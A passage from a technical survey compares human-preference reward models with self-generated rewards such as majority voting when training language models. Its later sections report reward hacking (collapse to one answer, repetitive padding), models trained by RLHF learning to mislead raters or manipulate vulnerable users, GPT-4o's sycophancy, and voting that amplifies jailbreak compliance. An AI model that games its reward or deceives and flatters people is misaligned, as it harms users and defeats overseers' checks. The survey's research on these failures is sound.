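The part with $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. With draws from a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the average maximum by less than the one before. The best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24.

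The part with $K$ limits how selective the policy can be. A general inequality about KL divergence shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. It matches the intuition from best-of-$n$ sampling, where a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ candidates, and the best of them is about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean.

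The smaller of the two limits applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. They also prove that some choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

The theorem does not predict that the gold reward will fall. The proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such a proxy too far neither raises nor lowers the gold reward. Real reward models are not the best possible estimates, and they also generalise between similar responses, which the theorem's assumption of independent rewards rules out. The formula is therefore better read as an upper bound than as a full account of over-optimisation.

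When the number of comparisons limits the attainable gain, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises that gain by a factor of $\sqrt{5/4}$, or about 12%. The next tenfold increase raises it by about 10%. Doubling the gain available from 10,000 comparisons would take $10^{16}$ comparisons, far more than people could ever make.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each. They grouped the responses into 300 pairs per prompt and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of responses, which assumes that a developer knows when to stop adding responses.

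For the 0.6B reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The data show strongly diminishing returns, but they don't establish that the logarithm needs a square root. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fitted the 0.6B model slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. For the larger models with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the gain in the experiment need not grow by exactly 12%.

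"Gold" in this study means the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, not human judgement or correctness. The curves show how well small models can learn to select responses that this large model scores highly. An earlier 70B reward model from the same Nemotron series preferred the correct response in only 63.2% of pairs on the PPE correctness test, so a response with a high gold reward may still be incorrect. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. They name tests with human preferences and policy training as next steps.

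How the data was added may also affect the result. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increased the number of prompts from about 33 to 333. Datasets with only a few comparisons per prompt cover many more topics for the same number of comparisons and might show a different curve.

### Fifteen million pairs from public votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, they paired two answers with different vote totals and treated the higher one as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs, far more human judgements than a laboratory could practically pay for. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

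More data steadily improved models of every size on tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent text that was off-topic or contained an inserted error. On six tests with objectively correct answers, the effect depended on model size. The 1.5B model did not improve. The 7B model improved slightly on two of the tests, but its loss rose on harder ones, such as GPQA. The 72B model improved on all six.

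On subjective tests, which measure agreement with the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4, more data did not steadily improve scores at any model size. The 72B model was also not noticeably better than the 7B model.

Wang and colleagues trace part of this to style. Early in training, the 72B model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and held steady on the others. As the model relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who reward length. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but adding data still didn't improve results.

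The labels in this experiment came entirely from human votes, yet the clearest gains were in recognising errors and, for the largest model, correct answers. This may be partly because StackExchange users often know the subject, and wrong answers tend to lose votes. Model size also matters, because a reward model can learn to prefer correct answers only if it can tell which answers are correct.

Training the 72B model on the votes before other preference data also improved its accuracy on a mathematics test. This first stage raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% when the second dataset was HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 expert comparisons. The gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%, when the second dataset had about 800,000 comparisons.

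### Quality against quantity

The formula of Aouad and colleagues treats all comparisons as equally good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how much their quality can matter. The team collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking them. In a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve the model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, did better than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

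People checked few of the pairs themselves. In the first stage, annotators verified a limited number, and language models used those as examples to label others, for a total of about one million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered or relabelled the remaining tens of millions without human help. The result therefore tests human judgement that models extended to many more pairs, and it doesn't show how useful 26 million separate human judgements would be.

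In a smaller experiment, most of the benefit of human labels came from helping annotators find out which response was right. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Adding pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good response to each prompt required, and 74.2 when they could use search engines, ask other language models and have code run. Preference labels made with this much help are harder to distinguish from checked answers.

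The strongest 8B model in the series, based on Llama, picked the correct response in 83.4% of pairs on PPE correctness, compared with 75.1% for the Qwen version. An experimental model that also learned from discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, reached 87.2%. These accuracies were measured on fixed sets of responses, so they don't show how far a policy could optimise against the models before the gold reward fell.

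### When the vote and accuracy part

The standard at least stays fixed during training when a reward model scores the answers, but majority voting bases the reward on the policy's own answers, and every update changes that policy.

He et al. followed this process on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems. On three competition tests, training on majority votes at first matched or slightly exceeded training on true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

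The team then varied the training settings one at a time. Updating after every prompt caused a collapse within 20 steps, because most of the updates used votes from a policy that had since changed. Updating once per full batch of 64 was the most stable. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Training was less stable with more rollouts per prompt, even though a vote among more rollouts is a better guide to the model's most likely answer. Accuracy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while training with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that more rollouts strengthen the push towards the majority answer. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula, in which the size of the push does not depend on how many rollouts vote.

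Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. It still came at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a different training algorithm. When the model trained on the DAPO problems, its average accuracy on three competition tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps. This peak was about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Accuracy then fell sharply as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

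A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns a perfect score, because the vote rewards agreement between rollouts regardless of whether the answer fits the question. The sharpening theorem predicts a milder end point, in which the model always gives the answer it initially favoured on each problem. Using one answer for every problem earns the same reward and may be easier to learn, particularly when the problems are hard.

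### A different failure for each reward

He and colleagues also compared five self-generated rewards on the same model and problems, tuning the settings separately for each. All five give confident outputs higher scores, but the model raised each score in a different way.

| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually, after smaller gains |
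| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Average log-probability per token | Responses filled with repetition |
| Negative token entropy | Responses filled with repetition |

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of about 35% and a 100-token response about 0.003%. A model rewarded for the probability of its whole response can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning.

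Averaging entropy over tokens removes the advantage of short responses but rewards padding. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text, which is easy to predict and has an entropy of 0.01 per token, the average falls to 0.13 and the reward rises, although the answer is no better.

Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the training settings in these experiments, but performance with it collapsed in every setting that Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. The two results may differ because of the length of training, since He and colleagues describe self-certainty as stable over a single pass through their data.

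Majority voting did somewhat better in the same study. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has had extra training in mathematics, on both mathematics and science. The other models improved only briefly or not at all. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

These results are less favourable than those of the 2026 reruns of majority voting described earlier, in which all five models improved on MATH-500. Those models trained on the test questions themselves, while Rahman and colleagues measured performance on separate questions. Voting seems more reliable for settling a model's answers to a known set of problems than for teaching it skills that carry over to new ones.

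### Why small problem sets are safer

More data makes a reward model better, but it can make training with majority voting more likely to collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed, with the reward rising as accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs with different random subsets, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

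Every run had the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the difference. The runs differed in repetition, since in 600 steps the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest.

Training that repeats a small set of problems can stop on its own. Once all rollouts for a problem agree, that problem no longer changes the model, and with 32 problems the model soon reaches this point on all of them. Shafayat and colleagues use this to explain why training on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME stayed stable. With a large set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its rollouts still disagree, and it can earn reward on all of them by giving the same answer to every problem.

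KL divergence measurements support He and colleagues' view that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, divergence from the starting model was about twice as large for the model trained on 512 problems as for the one trained on 32. This view is compatible with the explanation that the model stops receiving updates, since without updates it would also stop diverging from the starting model.

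Training on a small set does not always prevent collapse, however. In the same 2026 reruns, two models that could solve almost none of the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME collapsed when trained with voting on them. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one model and one source of problems, and it probably depends on how many of the initial votes are right. Small sets also limit how much a model can improve. Once its rollouts all agree, the model stops learning, which protects it from collapse but also means that further training will not improve it.

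### Ways to delay a collapse

Developers can keep the labels fixed as the policy changes. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every problem and used the winning answers as labels throughout training. If the winning answer is 40 for one problem and 7 for another, a policy that answers "1" to both earns nothing. Training was much more stable with these fixed labels, and accuracy was about as high as with fresh votes.

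Freezing the scorer does not always help, since the policy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit a frozen confidence score. A stored answer can be wrong, but the policy can earn its reward only by reaching that answer, whereas a frozen confidence score applies to any text the policy writes and so gives it more ways to exploit the reward. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that the model may also learn less from stored votes than from fresh ones.

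Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of the DAPO problems, judging difficulty either by how often the starting model was right or by the size of the majority among its answers. In both cases, the model kept improving through three passes and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the full set with true answers. Selecting problems by majority size needs no labels, but it works by leaving out the problems on which the model most needs help.

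A third approach improves the model before reinforcement learning begins. Majority voting had not improved the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems with the full reasoning included. Voting then raised its accuracy on mathematics and on a separate science test. Voting did not help when the solutions left out the reasoning, even though the model had trained on the same mathematical text.

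This remedy reintroduces labels at an earlier stage, because the researchers kept only worked solutions whose final answers had been checked and were correct. They argue that these examples taught the model to reach answers by steps that support them. Before this training, the Llama model quickly learned to earn high rewards, but its written reasoning often failed to justify its answers. The evidence about its reasoning is less direct, because a language model judged whether the reasoning justified the answers.

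### Collapse as a forecast

If a model collapses quickly because its most common answers are often wrong, the time to collapse might indicate how much the model would gain from ordinary training. He et al. tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, defining the collapse step as the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. By then, almost every rollout earns a reward it should not, because the model nearly always gives the same wrong answers.

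They compared this number with how much each model improved on the 2024 AIME after one pass of training on DAPO-17k with true answers. Models that took longer to collapse generally improved more. The collapse step predicted the gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt with its chance in 256. The alternative works badly for multiple-choice questions because a model that guesses 256 times will almost always pick the right option at least once.

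The test takes little compute in a deliberately unstable setting, where each model is updated after every prompt. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The researchers estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers.

A plausible reason for the link is that both methods depend on what the model can already do. Training with an answer key can only reinforce correct solutions that the model sometimes produces, and voting rewards correct answers only while they are common enough to win. But the sample has only seven models, and their collapse steps fall into two groups, one at 22 or below and one at 112 or above. The measure may therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones better than it ranks the models within each group.

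He et al. also say the test needs no true answers, but their definition uses reward accuracy, which cannot be calculated without them. A developer without true answers would have to use another sign of collapse, such as a majority-vote reward close to 1, and the paper does not test how well that would work.

They also found that smaller models sometimes collapsed later than larger ones, which complicates the idea that a late collapse indicates a more capable model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and in a Llama-based family a 3B model outlasted an 8B model by about 40 steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger reward models consistently allowed more optimisation.

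### What runs out

| | Human-preference reward model | Self-generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| **What runs out** | Comparisons that cover the kinds of response the policy now writes | Problems on which the model's favoured answers are mostly right |
| **What warns of it** | New human judgements stop improving while the score rises | The reward and KL divergence jump, and different problems get the same answer |
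| **What postpones it** | More and better-checked comparisons, a larger reward model, new comparisons during training | Stored votes, easier or fewer problems, training on worked reasoning beforehand |

Stopping early works for both rewards, but developers cannot use the training score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after actual performance peaks. They need some judgement from outside the training loop, though a small amount can be enough, whether it comes from people, an answer key or a check that does not change with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers to choose a stopping point. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its highest at the same step.

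## Where the two kinds of reward should disagree

Stopping training at the right moment doesn't help on problems where the reward favoured a wrong answer from the first training step. A human-preference reward model favours a wrong answer when most raters prefer it, and a majority vote does so when the model's most common answer is wrong. Either can happen without the other, so problems fall into four groups: both rewards favour a wrong answer, only the reward model does, only the majority vote does, or neither does.

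| | Model's consensus right | Model's consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters right** | Counting integers: both rewards favour the right answer | A changed bus timetable: only the raters do |
| **Raters wrong** | Waiting for two heads: only the vote does | How wings work: neither does |

The earlier counting problem belongs in the top left if the raters check the arithmetic and 40 wins the vote. The choice between the rewards then depends mostly on cost.

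For the top right, suppose a town moves its last bus from 23:10 to 22:40 after the model's pretraining data ends. Six of eight rollouts give the old time, and two tell the user to check the current timetable. Raters who live in the town prefer the cautious answers. Majority voting gives the six wrong rollouts an advantage of +0.58 and the two cautious ones −1.73. More rollouts would not help, because the model was never trained on the new time.

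The bottom left needs a wrong argument that persuades people and a right one that they struggle to follow. How many tosses of a fair coin does it take, on average, to get two heads in a row? A persuasive answer is four: two given tosses are as likely to be heads-heads as heads-tails, and heads-tails takes four tosses on average, so heads-heads must too. The correct answer is six. Let $E$ be the average wait from the start and $H$ the average further wait after a head. Then

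$$E = 1 + \tfrac12 H + \tfrac12 E, \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 E,$$

which gives $E = 6$. The persuasive argument overlooks that a tail after the first head sends you back to the start, whereas someone waiting for heads-tails who gets a second head is still only one toss away.

Suppose five of eight rollouts correctly answer 6 and the other three answer 4. Majority voting gives the correct rollouts an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. If 70% of raters prefer the symmetry argument for 4, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.85 in its favour. If responses with the same answer also score alike, the advantages are −0.77 for the correct rollouts and +1.29 for the wrong ones. GRPO discards the size of the gap, so the two rewards produce exactly opposite updates.

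In the bottom right, the model repeats a misconception that people hold. Nothing makes the air flowing over a wing meet the air below at the back edge, and in wind tunnels the air above arrives first. Many people learned at school, however, that the air above must speed up to meet the air below because the wing's curved top gives it farther to go. A small model trained on many texts with this explanation may give it in seven of eight rollouts, and raters who remember it will approve. Both rewards then favor the wrong answer, and a developer could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

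The model's consensus is right more often than the raters exactly when the bottom-left cell (model right, raters wrong) contains more problems than the top-right cell (raters right, model wrong). Overall accuracy doesn't determine how many problems are in each cell. In the earlier test of guessing an author's gender, people were right about 60% of the time and the model's coherent labels about 80%, so the bottom-left cell could contain from 20% to 40% of the pairs, and the top-right cell from none to 20%.

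### Training that misleads raters

Training can also move problems between cells, because a policy rewarded for people's approval can learn which wrong answers they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with human-preference rewards.) They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared the judgements with the true answers. The tasks were programming and answering questions about long passages.

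After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. Canavan and colleagues cite this result as a reason to look for ways to train models without human supervision. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, so the effect may be smaller for careful experts. But commercial raters also work under time limits, and the effect should grow as answers become harder to check.

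Later work suggests that average approval can hide the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

A commercial example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. It made the model, then the main one in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened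 the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The usual safeguards relied on much the same kind of approval. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The users' ratings accurately reflected what they liked, but it was a mistake to treat what people like in a single response as a measure of what is good for them.

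A majority vote could not have replaced those ratings, since conversations have no final answer to count. Coherent labels could have replaced them, but it isn't clear that those labels would have been less sycophantic, because a professor's endorsement also misled most label-free methods in the earlier stress tests.

### The argument from latent knowledge

The hope that label-free training can escape the limits of human raters depends on three claims: that a model represents what is true separately from what people believe, that coherence or agreement selects the representation of what is true, and that training then makes the model's answers follow that representation more closely.

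The claim about representation has some support. Predicting text often requires modelling whatever produced it, and a model that can do addition will predict a page of sums better than one that has only learned what such pages look like. Models can also go beyond what people have written. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention that AI has recently been solving open mathematics problems at a remarkable rate, and no rater could have supplied those answers in advance.

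But predicting text also requires modelling people who are wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that a model of internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and famous individuals. A representation of the truth would be one among many representations of people's beliefs.

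Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the resulting difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal state might reflect the theft, so its designers train a second network, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

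Two very different reporters fit that training data perfectly. One reports what the system knows, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the camera footage is misleading, which is when the designers most need the truth.

Label-free training does not resolve this ambiguity. A well-informed person's beliefs are also largely coherent, and eight rollouts can agree on them. If the reward selects what people would say, the model's consensus will be wrong wherever people are wrong. The bottom-left cell of the table would then be empty, and label-free rewards would lose their advantage over human raters.

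### Does coherence select the truth?

Burns and colleagues made the case for coherence in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced CCS, the probing method described earlier. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. If $x^+$ is a question answered "yes" and $x^-$ the same question answered "no", training the probe $p$ minimises

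$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two outputs to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from calling everything 50:50.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this requirement perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, the first term is $[h - (1 - (1-h))]^2 = 0$. One of the two outputs is always 0, so the second term is also 0, and no probe for truth can have a lower loss.

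A second theorem covers realistic probes, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. Any probe can be altered to report any property by replacing both outputs with one minus their value wherever the probe's verdict differs from that property. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term of the loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original second term favours low outputs for no good reason, so the researchers use a corrected version that treats high and low outputs alike. With that correction, the altered probe has the same loss as the original.

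The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a probe as simple as a weighted sum could express one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Which probe CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, so it has to be determined by experiment.

In their simplest experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, and the probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for CCS and two standard clustering methods, and many of the CCS probes perfectly identified which word had been added.

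Real data rarely contains anything so artificial. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose judgements everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This is consistent with the reporter that outputs what a person believes, but, as the researchers note, the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

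A third experiment presented Alice's view only indirectly. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and according to the examples in the prompt, Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answers for texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The two clustering methods mostly gave the right answers, so the evidence is weaker than in the cruder experiments.

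Prompt wording also mattered even when no distraction was planted. On TruthfulQA, asking Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths made the probes more accurate. A developer can choose such a prompt, but without true labels they have no principled way to know which wording brings out the model's knowledge.

ICM adds a stricter requirement, which should rule out features like "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues expect simulated beliefs to meet such requirements too, because a person's beliefs tend to satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge. Later stress tests, in which labels followed political leaning more closely than fact, fit this expectation, although they used a method that takes less compute than ICM.

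### Telling truth from what people would say

In a 2022 essay, Burns accepted that several features will look like truth but expected them to be few. Researchers could then list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, but even a long list could be manageable. If it had 1,000 candidates and each trusted answer ruled out half of those remaining, ten answers would be enough. These answers would have to come from cases where people are usually wrong but the truth is known, such as a popular belief that later measurements disproved. A few of them could narrow the list more than thousands of answers on which people are right.

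Economists have studied a similar problem with human witnesses, whose honesty nobody can check directly. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, in which each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. If everyone else is honest, a person earns the most by being honest too. ICM is similar in that it scores each label by how well the other labels predict it.

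The weakness of peer prediction is that honesty is not the only stable outcome. If everyone else gives the same report regardless of what they saw, copying that report can also earn the highest reward. The policies described earlier that ended up giving one answer to almost every problem had reached this kind of outcome. Human participants would have to coordinate to reach it, but rollouts come from the same weights, so the same updates change how all of them answer.

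*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes "surprisingly popular" voting, which is meant to find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% answer yes although it is not. People who know these two figures but are unsure of the truth will predict a share between them. If they start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and then update on their own hunches, their predictions average 73%. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted, and the method picks "no" although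 only 40% chose it. In the researchers' experiments, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

A developer could adapt this method by sampling the model's answers and its predictions of what people would say. If 60% of the answers gave the school explanation of how wings work but the model predicted that 85% of people would give it, the method would favour the alternative.

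The method helps with human crowds because people hold different evidence, and some of them know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Rollouts share one set of weights, so the adapted method must instead rely on a gap between the model's own view and its estimate of public opinion. That gap exists only if the model represents the truth separately from what people believe, which is the claim in dispute. Training would also create a new problem, because a policy could raise its reward by exaggerating how many people hold the conventional view.

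### What agreement amplifies

Voting strengthens whichever answer wins, and on some prompts that answer is harmful. This counts against the argument's last claim, that training strengthens the model's grasp of the truth. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small instruction-tuned models with majority voting on a mix of AMC problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They used 60 jailbreaks for every 100 problems and took a vote among 64 responses to each prompt. A separate safety model then judged the models' answers to jailbreaks not used in training.

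Training on mathematics alone left the rate of harmful answers roughly unchanged in almost every case. Adding jailbreaks usually made the models safer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2% on one set of jailbreaks but rose from 82% to 94% on another.

Khattar and colleagues' results only partly fit their conclusion that voting amplifies whichever behaviour dominates at the start. In three of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set, more than half of the initial answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers rose in one, barely changed in another (from 90% to 88%), and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

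Their account of how the votes were counted explains the discrepancy better. The program took the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ones. If 48 of 64 responses comply but no more than ten of those share an ending, 16 refusals that all end alike win the vote. Refusals therefore benefit from the scattering of the other responses, as correct answers do in mathematics, and it was luck that the harmful responses were the scattered ones here.

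Training can also make a model less safe without any harmful prompts. When the researchers replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary requests, all three models they reported on became more likely to give harmful answers. They attribute this to the training rewarding instruction-following in general. Prompts that combined a jailbreak with a mathematics problem had a stronger harmful effect. Agreement on the mathematical answer to such a prompt can reward the harmful text written alongside it.

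The models also learned less mathematics when jailbreak prompts were mixed in. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 22.0% on AMC and reached 31.5% after training on the problems alone. With jailbreaks added, it scored 18.1–21.7%, even though those runs were longer to compensate for the extra prompts. Responses also became less varied. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often replied that a question was a classic problem with the answer 0.

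Most of these prompts are in the top-right cell of the table or at risk of moving there. People can easily tell when a response is harmful, but the vote does not measure harm. A human-preference reward would probably have done better on the jailbreaks, though Khattar and colleagues did not train one for comparison.

### Judgement without a check

Deciding which research idea to pursue is harder for both kinds of reward, because there is no answer to vote on and experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

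Before the discussions, researchers choosing between two proposals for the same question agreed with each other only 53% of the time. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised preference, others agreed with it 68% of the time. The final test keeps 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

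The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to a little above half. With 92 pairs, almost all the models' scores were within the range of chance. Giving Fable 5 more computation raised its score from 48% to 60%, but the other models did not improve consistently.

Some errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, Fable 5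 was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs, much worse than guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues say both are at the frontier on general tests of agents.

A model trained on its own judgements of proposals would therefore reinforce preferences that experts mostly don't share. Ordinary preference data would have been little better, since a reward model fitted to the researchers' first impressions would have learned mostly noise. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that both sides had put in too little effort. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The test also treats the experts' preference as the right answer, so it cannot show where a model detected something they missed.

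Models do much better when they can see the results of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute, although the estimate is uncertain (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so feedback may not explain the whole difference from *TASTE*.

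Other studies find a similar division between choosing a direction and working out the details, but they disagree about which is harder. In political economy, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote using only literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That comparison has its own bias towards people, since an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

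### How developers divide the work

Published training recipes treat preference and correctness separately. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks for *DeepSeek-R1* and used preference rewards only near the end of training. It was concerned that learned reward models could lead to reward hacking, and that retraining them takes extra computing and complicates the process.

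*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the opposite order. The team, at the chipmaker Nvidia, first trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with preference rewards for about 800 steps. These rewards came from a 72-billion-parameter reward model fitted to 82,000 comparisons, most of them made by people. The team then trained the models in separate stages for following instructions, mathematics and programming, with rewards based on rules or running code. The last stage, for software repair, used a reward model that scored the repairs without running them.

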